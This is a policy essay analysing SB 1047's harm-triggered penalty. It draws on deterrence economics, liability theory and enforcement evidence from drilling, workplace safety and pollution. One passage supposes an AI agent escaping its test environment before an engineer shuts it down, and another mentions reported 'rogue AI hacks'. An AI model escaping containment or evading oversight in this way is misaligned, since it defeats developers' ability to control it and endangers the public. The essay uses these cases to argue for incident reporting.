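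One benefit Anthropic listed was that companies would have to adopt safety protocols and be honest with the public about them. It wrote that some companies still had no protocol and that nothing prevented others from making misleading statements about theirs. It did not mention that the amendments had removed the main fine for breaking those duties when nobody was hurt, even though a month earlier it had asked to keep that kind of enforcement.

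Anthropic's remaining worries were about the attorney general, who could still ask a court to enforce the entire bill by injunction before any harm occurred. Anthropic accepted that this early enforcement was much narrower than before, but called it "a vector for overreach".

Anthropic was also uneasy about the bill's audits. Developers would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the bill's safety duties, including the vague duty of reasonable care. The Government Operations Agency would write binding rules for the auditors. Anthropic feared that the agency could use those rules to shape what developers did, and so restore the prescriptive standards legislators had just removed. It thought this unlikely because developers did not have to adopt an auditor's recommendations, but it found the text ambiguous.

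In its second letter, Anthropic also gave rough dates for the argument for deterrence. It wrote that prescriptive rules might make more sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two to three years. It also thought that serious misuse of AI might become possible in as little as one to three years. If both estimates were right, the dangerous period could begin before anyone knew enough to write good rules. Anthropic called this the "key dilemma" of AI regulation and recommended rules that could adapt quickly.

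Anthropic allowed that prescriptive rules might gradually become appropriate as the industry matured. In the meantime, it did not think that publishing safety protocols would be enough, because a company could publish a very weak one and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It wanted a stronger incentive as well, and suggested liability for catastrophes, regulation through insurance, or private regulators with a stake in preventing disasters, but did not suggest fines for noncompliance.

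### Whether the state had to wait for a disaster

The obvious objection to the August amendment is that it made California wait for a disaster. In June, the Privacy Committee had quoted a version of this objection from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The think tank argued that governments will almost certainly act too late if they wait for concrete harms before regulating frontier AI. It said that AI advances faster than governments make policy, that nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and that powerful models spread quickly once they exist.

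The objection applies only partly to SB 1047. A small injury or an imminent threat would have been enough for a fine. More importantly, the bill's duties did not depend on harm, and many applied before a developer had even trained its model. The think tank was arguing against having no rules until harm occurs. SB 1047 had many rules, and only the main penalty for breaking them required harm or an imminent threat.

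The dispute depends on whether companies will obey rules that carry no fine until harm occurs or is imminent. The Privacy Committee opened its analysis with some evidence that they might not, an open letter from current and former employees of frontier AI companies. The signatories wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that the companies' own governance arrangements would not be enough to change this. The signatories had worked at these companies, which gives their view some weight, but they were making a general claim about oversight and had not studied how companies respond to different kinds of penalty.

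Calvin defended the amendment briefly, writing that it narrowed liability "in a manner that still protects public safety". His overview suggests two ways the bill might have protected the public. The attorney general would see developers' protocols and audit reports, including unredacted copies on request, so she could discover a problem before it hurt anyone. She could then seek an injunction, and Calvin described the bar for one as "high but reachable when truly necessary".

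This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's letter of August 21. Supporters argued that injunctions would keep the public safe without early fines, while Anthropic saw the same power as a remaining danger to developers. The provision says only "injunctive or declaratory relief", so they disagreed about how judges would apply it. The more readily judges granted orders, the better protected the public would be and the more serious Anthropic's worry. A strict standard would leave Anthropic little to fear, but it would also give the public less protection than the sponsors implied.

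Even with a willing judge, injunctions could not have fully replaced fines. They would have let California act against a known danger before it grew, but the attorney general would have had to find out about a violation while there was still something to stop. A developer that expected to get away with a shortcut, or to correct it as soon as the attorney general complained, would have had little to lose by trying. The objection therefore still holds on this point, because injunctions would have given developers little reason to avoid creating a danger in the first place.

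### What the opponents disputed

In June, the committee listed the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, all industry associations, among the bill's opponents. The objections it quoted from the California Chamber were about the bill's duties and who should be liable, not whether a fine should require harm.

Legislators addressed some of these objections. The Chamber complained that, to be exempt from most of the bill, a developer had to show before training a model that it would not be dangerous, which the developer could not know until it had trained and tested the model. The committee agreed that this was confusing and removed the exemption. Developers then had to comply with the bill whatever their models could do, which was probably not what the Chamber wanted. The Chamber also feared that requiring a shutdown capability would prevent companies from releasing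 open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. The committee limited that requirement to copies under the developer's control.

The Chamber objected more fundamentally to holding developers responsible for what other people do with their models. It argued that liability should rest with "the user who intended to do harm", because a developer cannot foresee or block every misuse. Anthropic disagreed. Its laptop comparison was meant to show that AI developers can block a good deal of misuse and should be held responsible if they don't try. The August amendments moved slightly towards the Chamber's position by clarifying that a developer was not responsible if its model had made no material difference to an attacker, but they did not adopt the principle that liability should rest with the user.

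The harm limit did not resolve this dispute and may have made it more important. The state can prove a violation from the developer's own records, but when the fine depends on harm, a developer sued over misuse can blame the misuser. The limit was meant to reassure the industry, yet many penalty cases would have centred on the industry's main complaint about the bill.

The August amendments did not produce an easier vote either. The Senate had passed the earlier, stricter version 32 to 1. After the changes, the Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate approved the final text 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Opposition had many other causes by then, so the results don't show that the harm limit lost any votes, but they do suggest that it did little to reduce opposition.

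### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later wrote that he had acknowledged the risks but stressed the "evidence dilemma", that a government must either act on thin evidence or wait for better evidence that may arrive too late. The committee quoted him as agreeing with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting to protect the public.

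Newsom's quoted remark is poor evidence that he either objected to the penalty clause or approved of it. The remark is about when the state should act and does not mention fines. Someone who held that view could favour fines for every violation, or early duties with fines only after harm. Newsom also presented the remark as a point of agreement with Wiener, who had just put a harm trigger into his own bill.

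The Legislature did not override him. CalMatters lists the bill as failed, with the Senate's consideration of the veto still pending.

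## What a penalty that waits for harm deters

If a developer can be fined only after harm occurs, it will probably never be fined for skipping a safety step, because most skipped steps hurt nobody. It might still take the step if the possible fine is large enough. Economists have studied since the 1960s how large the fine has to be, and the answer depends heavily on how often the company would actually have to pay.

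### The expected penalty

In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. Lawbreakers in this account differ from other people in what they stand to gain or lose, not in their motives. How often someone offends therefore depends partly on the chance of conviction and the severity of the punishment, and raising either makes offending less attractive.

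For someone who is indifferent to risk, only the product of the two matters. A 50 percent chance of a $100 fine and a 1 percent chance of a $5,000 fine both cost him $50 on average. A harm trigger adds another condition, so there are three numbers to multiply:

*expected penalty = chance that the violation causes harm × chance that the state proves its case × size of the penalty*

Suppose a developer has spent $200 million on the computing power to train a model, and has promised in its safety protocol to run a test that costs $6 million. Skipping the test adds a 1 percent chance of an accident that does $1 billion of harm. If the accident happens, the state has an even chance of proving its case. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The test is worth running because it prevents $10 million of expected harm for $6 million.

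If the penalty is 10 percent of the cost of computing power, as for a first violation under SB 1047, the developer can owe at most $20 million. It has a 1 percent chance of causing the accident and then a 50 percent chance of losing in court, so the expected penalty is $100,000, which gives it little reason to spend $6 million.

If the developer also had to pay the full $1 billion in damages whenever the case against it succeeded, its expected payment would rise by $5 million, to $5.1 million. It could still expect to come out $900,000 ahead by skipping the test.

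To deter the developer, the penalty alone would have to exceed $1.2 billion, six times what the computing power cost. If the developer also expected to pay full damages, the penalty would only have to add the remaining $1 million in expected cost. That would still take a fine of more than $200 million, or ten times the cap for a first violation.

Suppose instead that the law has a noncompliance trigger, and the state detects and proves 40 percent of violations. The same $20 million fine then has an expected cost of $8 million, so the developer runs the test. But if the legislature caps the fine at $1 million, the expected cost falls to $400,000, and skipping the test is again cheaper than running it.

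| What the developer might have to pay | Amount | Chance of paying | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-triggered penalty, 10 percent of compute | $20 million | 0.5% | $0.1 million |
| Full damages | $1 billion | 0.5% | $5 million |
| Noncompliance penalty, 10 percent of compute | $20 million | 40% | $8 million |
| Noncompliance penalty with a low cap | $1 million | 40% | $0.4 million |

In this example, switching to an early trigger multiplies the expected penalty by 80, and lowering the cap to $1 million divides it by 20. A legislature that did both would lose much of the increase from the early trigger.

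The example leaves out some costs that courts don't impose. A developer that the public blamed for a $1 billion accident would lose customers, and perhaps employees, even if the state failed to prove its case. Losses of just over $90 million would raise the expected cost of skipping the test enough to make the developer run it. A well-known company could easily lose that much, so it might behave well under a harm trigger, though the fine would be only a small part of the reason.

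### The case for waiting

Becker's theory also contains an argument for rare, large penalties. Police, investigators and courts cost money, while a fine mostly moves money from one party to another, so it costs society little beyond the expense of collecting it. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the state can halve the chance of punishment, double the fine and get the same deterrence for less money. Taken to its limit, this argument favors a tiny chance of an enormous fine.

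A harm trigger can save the state money, because it doesn't have to inspect every developer every year and opens an expensive case only when something has gone wrong. But the penalty deters as much as before only if the fine rises as the chance of paying it falls. To match the $8 million expected cost of the noncompliance penalty, the harm-triggered penalty in the example would have to be $1.6 billion. In August 2024, California's legislators made the main fine in SB 1047 much less likely but left its percentages unchanged.

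Deterrence also depends on a board's attitude to risk. A cautious board might fear a small chance of a ruinous fine more than the average cost suggests, which would make a penalty that waits for harm more effective, while a board that liked to gamble would fear it less. Becker cited studies of seven serious crimes in which offenders generally responded more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of punishment, which in his theory implies a taste for risk. Those studies covered crimes such as robbery and car theft, so they are weak evidence about corporate boards. Becker also mentioned that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very severe, in which case raising the fine would make it less likely to be imposed.

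A better argument for the harm trigger is about knowledge. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared two ways of controlling dangerous activities: making people pay for the harm they do, and setting safety rules in advance. He identified four considerations that decide between them:

- whether the company or the public authority knows more about the risk
- whether the company could pay in full for the harm
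- whether it would face a suit at all
- how much each system costs to run

The companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts the first three into mathematics. Each company decides how much to spend on care, written *x*. More spending lowers the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*). If an accident happens it does harm *h*, which differs from company to company. Society would like each company to minimise the total cost of care and expected harm:

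*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

Each company knows its own *h*, but the regulator knows only how *h* varies across the industry. It therefore has to set one standard for everybody, and the best choice is the level of care that would suit a company of average danger. Safer companies then spend too much on care, and more dangerous ones spend too little. Liability avoids this problem because a company that knows it is unusually dangerous has a reason to be unusually careful.

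For AI developers, the argument is strongest for precautions that turn out to be useless. Suppose a developer commits in its protocol to two tests that cost $6 million each, then learns that one prevents $10 million of expected harm and the other prevents nothing. If it always had to pay for the harm it caused, it would run only the useful test. If it faced the $8 million expected penalty for skipping either test, it would run both and waste $6 million. Under a harm trigger, it could skip the useless test without being penalized, which is what Anthropic wanted when it argued that companies should be free to discover which precautions work.

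However, the developer in the original example faces only $5.1 million in expected penalties and damages for skipping the useful test, so it would run neither test. Its better knowledge helps the public only if it expects to bear nearly the whole cost of an accident. If it expects to bear half, it can use that knowledge to identify and skip precautions that would cost it more than they save it, including some whose benefit to the public exceeds their cost.

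It is also unclear how much more developers know about catastrophes than regulators do. In an extension of the model, Shavell splits the harm into a part that only the company can observe and a part that only the regulator knows. If companies underestimate the second part, they take even less care under liability than they would with an accurate estimate, and a regulator can correct the error by raising the standard. If they overestimate it, the error makes up for some of the missing deterrence.

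A similar split is plausible for AI. A developer knows how it trained its model and what the tests found, while a government may know more about which groups are trying to build a biological weapon. Suppose the developer in the example believes skipping the test adds a 0.1 percent chance of disaster, when the true figure is 1 percent. Even if it were certain to lose in court and pay for all the harm, it would put the expected cost at only about $1 million, so no improvement in the courts would persuade it to run the test.

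### Using rules and liability together

In Shavell's model, the best policy is usually a safety standard together with liability for harm, and the standard can be lower than it would be without liability. The standard makes the least careful companies meet a minimum, and liability gives more dangerous companies a reason to exceed it.

This works only if liability still gives companies some reason to take care. When companies are very unlikely to be sued, or have very little to lose, none of them does more than the standard requires. The regulator should then set the standard as though liability did not exist. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983), a working-paper version of his comparison, concludes that heavily regulated activities, especially those with significant hazards to health or the environment, "ought to be directly constrained in important ways".

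That conclusion supports safety rules for dangerous AI models more clearly than it supports fines for breaking them. In the mathematical model, a company must meet the standard before it can operate at all, so every company complies. A rule with a modest fine is weaker because a company can break it and risk the fine, as the developer facing a $1 million cap does in the example.

SB 1047's main penalty also differs from Shavell's version of liability. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so it has to consider whether the activity is worth the danger. SB 1047's penalty also required a violation, so it gave a compliant developer no reason to consider whether to release the model at all. A noncompliance penalty doesn't provide that reason either. Only damages awarded without proof of carelessness could.

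### Proof and delay

The example assumes that the state proves its case half the time, which may be too high. The state would have to show that this developer's model was involved, that the developer broke a rule, and that the harm would not have happened without the violation. If it had an independent 80 percent chance of proving each point, it would win about 51 percent of its cases. At 60 percent for each, it would win about 22 percent, and the expected cost of full damages would fall from $5 million to about $2.2 million.

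Companies that damage health or the environment often escape suits, as Shavell noted, because nobody can trace the harm to its source or because it is spread across too many people. A civil penalty helps with the second problem. If a model's failure costs ten million people $20 each, few will hire a lawyer, but an attorney general can bring one case for all the losses. She can't trace the harm any more easily than they can, though. An attacker might use several models, or download one and run it on his own computers, where the developer keeps no records.

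Causation is also hard to prove because civil courts generally require a claim to be more likely than not true. Suppose the chance of an accident is 1 percent if the developer runs the test and 2 percent if it doesn't. When an accident follows a skipped test, there is a 50 percent chance that the test would have prevented it, which falls just short of the standard. A developer could therefore double the danger to the public and win every case in which the court had only these statistics.

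The opposite error is possible too. If the chance of an accident with the test were only 0.5 percent, and skipping it still added 1 percentage point, the chance that skipping the test caused a given accident would be two in three. The developer would lose every such case and pay for all the accidents, including the one-third that would have happened anyway. Better evidence would reduce both errors. For example, if the attacker exploited the weakness that the test is designed to find, the state would have a strong case whatever the averages were.

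A developer that skips a test also avoids creating evidence that could show it knew of a weakness and released the model anyway. The attorney general then has to reconstruct, perhaps years later, what the test would have found. If noncompliance alone triggers the penalty, the missing test result is itself the evidence of the violation.

Delay weakens the penalty further. Suppose the accident happens five years after the model's release, and the court case takes another three. If the company could earn 10 percent a year on its money, $5 million of expected damages eight years away is equivalent to paying about $2.3 million today. The managers who saved the $6 million may also have left by then.

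Until harm occurs, competitors can see that skipping the test has cost a developer nothing. A careful company spends $6 million that its rival keeps, and it may have to spend that again for every model it releases. A single large judgment could change how the whole industry behaves, but only after at least one accident.

### Companies that cannot pay

These calculations assume that the developer can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) examines what happens when it can't. Shavell calls a company judgment-proof if it can't pay the full amount for which a court might hold it liable. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 the same as one that would make him liable for $30,000. Shavell's larger example is an electric company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

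In the 1983 model, a company with assets *y* and a probability *q* of facing a suit chooses its spending on care to minimise:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × (the smaller of *h* and *y*)

Once the harm exceeds the company's assets, a larger harm does not make the company more careful. In the 1986 paper, companies with very few assets take no care under strict liability, and those with more assets take more care.

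In the example, the penalty had to exceed $1.2 billion to deter the developer by itself. If the developer is worth only $1 billion, no penalty for harm is large enough to do that. Even if a court awarded $5 billion or added punitive damages, the developer's expected cost would remain 0.5 percent of $1 billion, or $5 million. A noncompliance penalty has to exceed only $15 million to deter the same violation, because the developer is much more likely to pay it. Many more companies could pay $15 million than $1.2 billion.

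The problem can also affect the largest AI developers, even though they could pay $1.2 billion, because it depends on a company's size relative to the harm it could do. In the next table, the developer has $20 billion in assets, and the expected harm from skipping the test stays at $10 million as the disaster becomes rarer and larger. The state still proves half its cases. In each of the last two columns, the remedy shown is the only one.

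| Added chance of disaster | Harm | Expected penalty at 10 percent of compute | Expected damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 billion | $100,000 | $5 million |
| 0.1% | $10 billion | $10,000 | $5 million |
| 0.01% | $100 billion | $1,000 | $1 million |
| 0.001% | $1 trillion | $100 | $100,000 |

The test is equally valuable to society in every row. The expected penalty shrinks from the first row on because it depends on the cost of computing power, not the harm. Expected damages start to shrink only when the harm exceeds the company's assets. In the last two rows, the penalty adds nothing to the damages because both would come out of the same $20 billion. Harm-based sanctions are therefore weakest against the rare, enormous disasters that SB 1047's safety duties mainly addressed.

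A penalty that requires both harm and a violation might deter somewhat better than one that requires harm alone. Shavell found that companies with too few assets to cover the harm may still take proper care under a negligence rule, which makes them liable only if they were careless. They gain more from taking care under this rule because proper care removes their liability altogether, while under strict liability it only makes them less likely to have to pay.

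Suppose again that the chance of an accident is 1 percent with the $6 million test and 2 percent without it, and that the state always proves its case. Under strict liability, the test reduces the chance of losing everything by one percentage point, which is worth $6 million only to a company with at least $600 million to lose. Under a negligence rule, a company that runs the test isn't liable for an accident, so the test removes the whole 2 percent chance of losing everything, and a company with just over $300 million will run it.

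SB 1047 probably would have lost this advantage. In Shavell's version of the rule, a careless company pays for any accident, while SB 1047's penalty covered only accidents that the violation caused. If courts could reliably tell which accidents those were, the $600 million threshold would return. The causation requirement is fairer to the developer, but it leaves more companies with too little reason to be careful.

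The threat of prison could deter people whose companies have nothing to lose, although Shavell pointed out that imprisonment is costly to society. He also considered compulsory insurance, and in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) he added that it tends to improve safety when insurers can see how careful their customers are and to weaken it when they can't.

### What happened when Texas drillers had to carry bonds

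The best test of the judgment-proof theory comes from oil and gas. When a well stops producing, its operator has to plug it to keep it from polluting groundwater and leaking methane. An operator that goes bankrupt first can leave the state to pay for the plugging. In 2012, nearly 5,000 companies reported oil or gas production in Texas, and the vast majority had less than $2 million in annual revenue.

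Texas began requiring some producers to carry bonds in 1991 and extended the requirement to all of them in 2001. Most small companies met it with a surety bond, in which an insurer promises to pay the state up to a fixed sum if the driller goes out of business and leaves environmental costs behind. Insurers charge more to companies with weak finances or poor safety records, so a driller that had been counting on bankruptcy to avoid these costs now had to pay for some of its risks in advance.

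Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, used the fact that companies' deadlines were spread through the year to separate the effect of the bonds from changes in oil prices or anything else that affected all the drillers at once. Each company had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, and that date depended on when it had first applied for one, sometimes many years earlier. The timing of the deadlines was therefore unrelated to how safe the companies were.

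About 6 percent of producers left the market immediately, which raised the usual rate of exit by almost 70 percent. Most of them were small, and they were more likely than others to have poor environmental records. Among the companies that stayed, the smallest 80 percent cut their oil production by about 4 percent on average, while production at the largest 20 percent did not change. Fewer companies abandoned unplugged wells, and blowouts and violations of water protection rules also fell.

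The published version, *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019), reports that most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. A chart in the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) shows that average violations of the water rules fell noticeably at small drillers from the two years before the 2001 law to the two years after, but barely changed at large ones. This comparison is simpler than the one based on renewal dates, but it fits the theory, because the large companies already had enough assets to worry about their liabilities.

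Older studies with weaker methods reached similar conclusions. Boomhower describes one in which Alberini and Austin found fewer toxic accidents in states that imposed strict liability, except among the smallest firms. In another, Ringleb and Wiggins argued that small firms multiplied in dangerous industries in the 1970s as courts became tougher on slow-acting hazards such as carcinogens at work. Boomhower objects that in such studies, states, industries and firms of different sizes also differ in other ways, such as experience, that could explain the results.

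The Texas evidence shows that bankruptcy protection changes how real companies behave, but it is less informative about how large the effect would be for AI developers. The drillers were mostly tiny, and the harms were common enough for insurers to price. For the worst risks, even the biggest AI developer is in the small drillers' position, because no developer could pay for the disaster in the last row of the table. It is reasonable to compare a leading developer to the large drillers, which did not need a bond to make them behave, but plugging a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, and a large oil company can pay that many times over.

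More recent work on oil wells suggests that large companies can also pass their liabilities to smaller ones. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises a study by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman of hundreds of thousands of wells in four states between 1992 and 2023. About 8 percent of wells change operators in a typical year, and the least valuable wells tend to go to smaller companies. Five years after a transfer, wells that no longer produce are 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than similar wells that stayed with their operators, and the gap is larger when the buyer is small.

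Some of these sales have an innocent explanation. A small company with low costs may be able to run an old well profitably after a large one would have given up, and the researchers found that wells sold to small firms were more likely to stay in production. That doesn't explain why buyers leave idle wells unplugged. Some of the gap may be because the wells that are sold are worse to begin with, but the gap is also what we would expect if large companies were selling their clean-up costs to firms that may never pay them.

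AI developers could do something similar without selling anything. Under SB 1047, the legal developer of a fine-tuned model could have been a start-up with little money left after the training run. If the start-up skipped a required test and a disaster followed, the state could collect only what the company still had, unless the state could prove that the original developer had also broken a rule. A fine for the skipped test would come from the same small company, but the state could collect it while the company was still in business.

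## What a penalty for noncompliance deters

A developer that expects nobody to notice a skipped test has little reason to fear a fine for it, even if the law allows the fine before there is any harm or imminent threat. To deter noncompliance, the law also needs a duty clear enough for a court to tell when a developer has broken it, a way for the state to find out, and a fine that outweighs what the developer saves by not complying.

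In the earlier example of a $6 million test, a $20 million fine deters the developer only if the state detects and proves more than 30 percent of violations. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if the state detected and proved every violation.

A $1 million fine can still enforce duties that cost little to obey, such as posting a protocol that already exists. Reporting an incident may seem equally inexpensive, but the news can lead to larger losses. A developer that expects to lose a $50 million contract if it admits a security failure has far more to lose from reporting than from the fine. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes this problem in laws on disclosing training data. Violations of California's unfair competition law carry penalties of up to $2,500 each, while an honest disclosure could expose a developer to much larger claims under copyright or privacy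 law, so a developer may rationally decide to break the disclosure rule.

The state can learn of a breach from a company's website, an employee, an auditor or the company's own records, but its officials have to understand what they read. Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is building up his office's expertise through an AI oversight programme. In the same interview, he said of an investigation into the AI company xAI that stopping a practice does not excuse a company for what it has already done. Unlike an injunction, a fine can penalise that past conduct.

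### What a harm trigger misses

If the state can penalize a developer only for actual harm or an imminent threat, hiding a problem can save the developer the cost of fixing it. It can also help the developer avoid a penalty if somebody gets hurt later, because the state has less evidence of the cause. If the law requires disclosure and punishes noncompliance, hiding the problem is itself a violation.

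There is some evidence that fines deter concealment. In his testimony to a congressional subcommittee, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine (2012) said that the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled after OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s. He mentioned this as a reason not to trust employers' injury logs. It also suggests that many plants had been leaving injuries out, and that fining a few led others to keep better records.

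Near misses are even easier to hide. Suppose an AI agent escapes its test environment and an engineer shuts it down before it reaches any outside system. If penalties require actual harm or an imminent threat, the developer can keep the escape secret without risking a penalty. If the developer has to report it, other developers can look for the same weakness, and the state can build a record of failures without waiting for a disaster.

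A fine can also discourage reporting, though, if the report would reveal that the developer had skipped a required safeguard. In *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance*, a review for the US Environmental Protection Agency, Shimshack (2007) describes a study of hazardous waste by Stafford. Serious violations fell in states that spent more on the environment, but record-keeping violations rose. Companies may have polluted less, or they may have stopped reporting their pollution. Legislators can reduce this problem by making the fine for hiding an incident much larger than the fine for whatever the report reveals.

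Limiting penalties to actual harm or imminent threat can also leave false statements unpunished. If a developer announces that it ran a pathogen test when it didn't, officials and customers may rely on the claim for years without anyone getting hurt. If the law requires developers to be truthful and penalizes noncompliance itself, the attorney general can sue once she has the announcement and evidence that no test took place.

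A penalty for noncompliance applies only when a developer violates a duty set by the law. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's hack in 2026, which Senator Wiener called a mistake. Returning to a harm trigger would not have closed this gap by itself, because SB 1047's main penalty also required a violation.

### Publishing, telling the truth and taking care

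Some duties are much easier to enforce than others.

| Duty | What an official has to compare | What the developer can still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a protocol | The website and the legal requirement | Very little |
| Report an incident on time | The date of discovery and the date of the report | Whether the event counts, and when staff discovered it |
| Describe tests truthfully | The public statement and the test records | Whether an error was important enough to matter |
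| Follow the protocol | The protocol and the company's conduct | What the protocol means |
| Take reasonable care | The company's conduct and what a careful developer would have done | Almost everything |

An official can enforce the first three without deciding which precautions prevent disasters. To enforce a duty of reasonable care, she has to decide that, and the developer will have experts who disagree. The duty is still useful because it applies to dangers that no specific rule covers, but a developer that can't tell in advance whether it is breaking the law may be too cautious or not cautious enough.

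The clarity of a rule seems to matter in workplaces too. Emile Tompa of the Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research organisation, led a review of studies on safety enforcement. His team found strong evidence that smoking bans reduced workers' exposure to smoke, but moderate evidence that new safety laws in general did not reduce injuries. He suggested this was partly because anyone can see whether a workplace is obeying a smoking ban, while compliance with an ergonomics standard is harder to judge.

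The state can easily enforce the duty to be truthful only if it can see the company's records. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) says the contents of developers' reports "may be difficult to verify", but argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead. That seems optimistic when an honest report could delay a valuable product. The same paper describes a better safeguard, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment.

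Vague statements are also hard to prove false. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the system cards that developers publish about their models often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little detail about their methods. If a company says only that outside experts examined a model, the statement could be true even if the examination lasted just two hours. A law that requires truthfulness therefore also has to specify what developers must disclose.

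### Evidence from workplaces

The best-known evidence on early enforcement comes from Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, which randomly selected workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection between 1996 and 2006. In a *Science* paper, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were not selected. Inspections reduced annual injuries by 9.4 percent and injury costs by 26 percent, and the improvement lasted at least five years. The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than employers' logs, where better record-keeping after an inspection would have distorted the result.

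They found no sign that inspections damaged the firms. About 4.4 percent of inspected firms closed before 2006, compared with 5.6 percent of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Sales, employment and credit ratings did not suffer either.

The study was less random than its title suggests because the researchers did not have the full list from which Cal/OSHA drew its names and had to build their own comparison group. The Department of Labor therefore rated the study's causal evidence "moderate."

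The same researchers later studied a true lottery, which federal OSHA had used to choose among 13,251 hazardous workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures, which helped fund the study, reports in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* that being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3 percent over about four years, a result that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The published version, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, reported a 9 percent reduction over five years for each inspection. The first estimate is for being chosen and the second is for being inspected, and OSHA did not inspect every workplace it chose and inspected some it had not chosen. The 3 percent estimate deserves more weight because it follows the analysis the researchers had committed to in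 advance.

An inspector can improve safety just by pointing out a hazard, so to learn what fines add, researchers have compared inspections that led to penalties with those that didn't. In *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety* (2016), Tompa's team reviewed 43 studies selected from 11,947 search results and found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries. There is also evidence that inspections without penalties do *not* reduce injuries. The Institute for Work & Health first described this evidence as moderate, but calls it strong in *Health and safety inspections with penalties effectively reduce work injuries*.

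That comparison may overstate the effect of fines. Inspectors penalise workplaces where they find something wrong, and those workplaces have the most to fix. An inspection without a penalty may achieve little because the workplace was already safe.

Other reviewers are less confident. Cochrane's *Inspections to prevent occupational diseases and injuries*, a 2013 review of 23 studies, called the effect of fines uncertain and rated the evidence as low to very low quality. It concluded that inspections probably reduce injuries in the long term, by between 3 and 23 percent.

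The effect may also depend on the employer's size. Mendeloff and Gray (2005) found that inspections prevented injuries at smaller workplaces, especially non-union ones with fewer than a hundred workers, but not at those with more than 250. This weakens the case for applying the results to a company like OpenAI. Large employers may already have safety departments that find what an inspector would, or the fines may be too small to influence them.

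### Evidence from pollution

The environmental studies are more encouraging about fining large companies. In one study from Shimshack's review, he and Ward examined water pollution from 217 pulp and paper mills. An additional fine reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year, and most of the improvement came from mills that had not been fined. Larger fines had larger effects, while notices of violation without a fine had little effect.

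The effect faded quickly, with the reduction down to about 27 percent by the second year. This suggests that managers kept revising their view of how strict the regulator was. California could not expect one early case against an AI developer to keep other developers careful for a decade.

Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan surveyed managers at 233 firms. Of the respondents, 89 percent could recall an enforcement action against another company, and 63 percent had taken some environmental step after hearing of one. They often could not remember the size of the penalty. The researchers concluded that other companies' fines work more as a reminder than as a threat. Frontier AI developers are few and watch each other closely, so a fine against one would probably attract the attention of all of them.

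Attention is not enough if breaking the rule remains profitable, but raising the fine also has limits. After a rule change raised potential fines 10- to 20-fold, the chance of a violation fell by only about 15 percent among the 8,411 facilities Stafford studied, all of which produced hazardous waste. In a separate study, she found that state strict liability laws had no consistent effect on violations. Her studies come close to comparing the two triggers for a penalty, noncompliance and harm, but they measure how often companies broke rules, and liability for harm might make a company safer without making it comply more often.

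Shimshack (2014), in *The Economics of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement*, called environmental laws without monitoring and enforcement "largely nonbinding guidance". Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, concluded that enforcement reduces emissions as well as violations, so companies do more than correct their paperwork. However, many of the studies in Shimshack's earlier review relied on self-reported discharges from the plants.

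None of this research can show how much a fine would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Injuries and discharges are common enough to count, so researchers can tell whether companies that obey a rule do less damage. But if ten AI developers each had a one in a thousand chance per year of contributing to a disaster, we would expect about one disaster a century, and a rule that halved the risk would make it one every two centuries. Nobody could detect that difference in time to act on it. The studies support the narrower claim that companies break fewer rules when they expect regulators to check on them and fine them, but not that the rules prevent catastrophes.

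### Whether AI developers keep their promises

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and openness. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence from 16 companies up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

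A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, and may have good reasons not to publish the details of its security. The low scores are better evidence that outsiders could not check the commitments than that companies ignored them. The companies also faced no fines for breaking the commitments, so we can't learn from this study how companies behave when fines apply.

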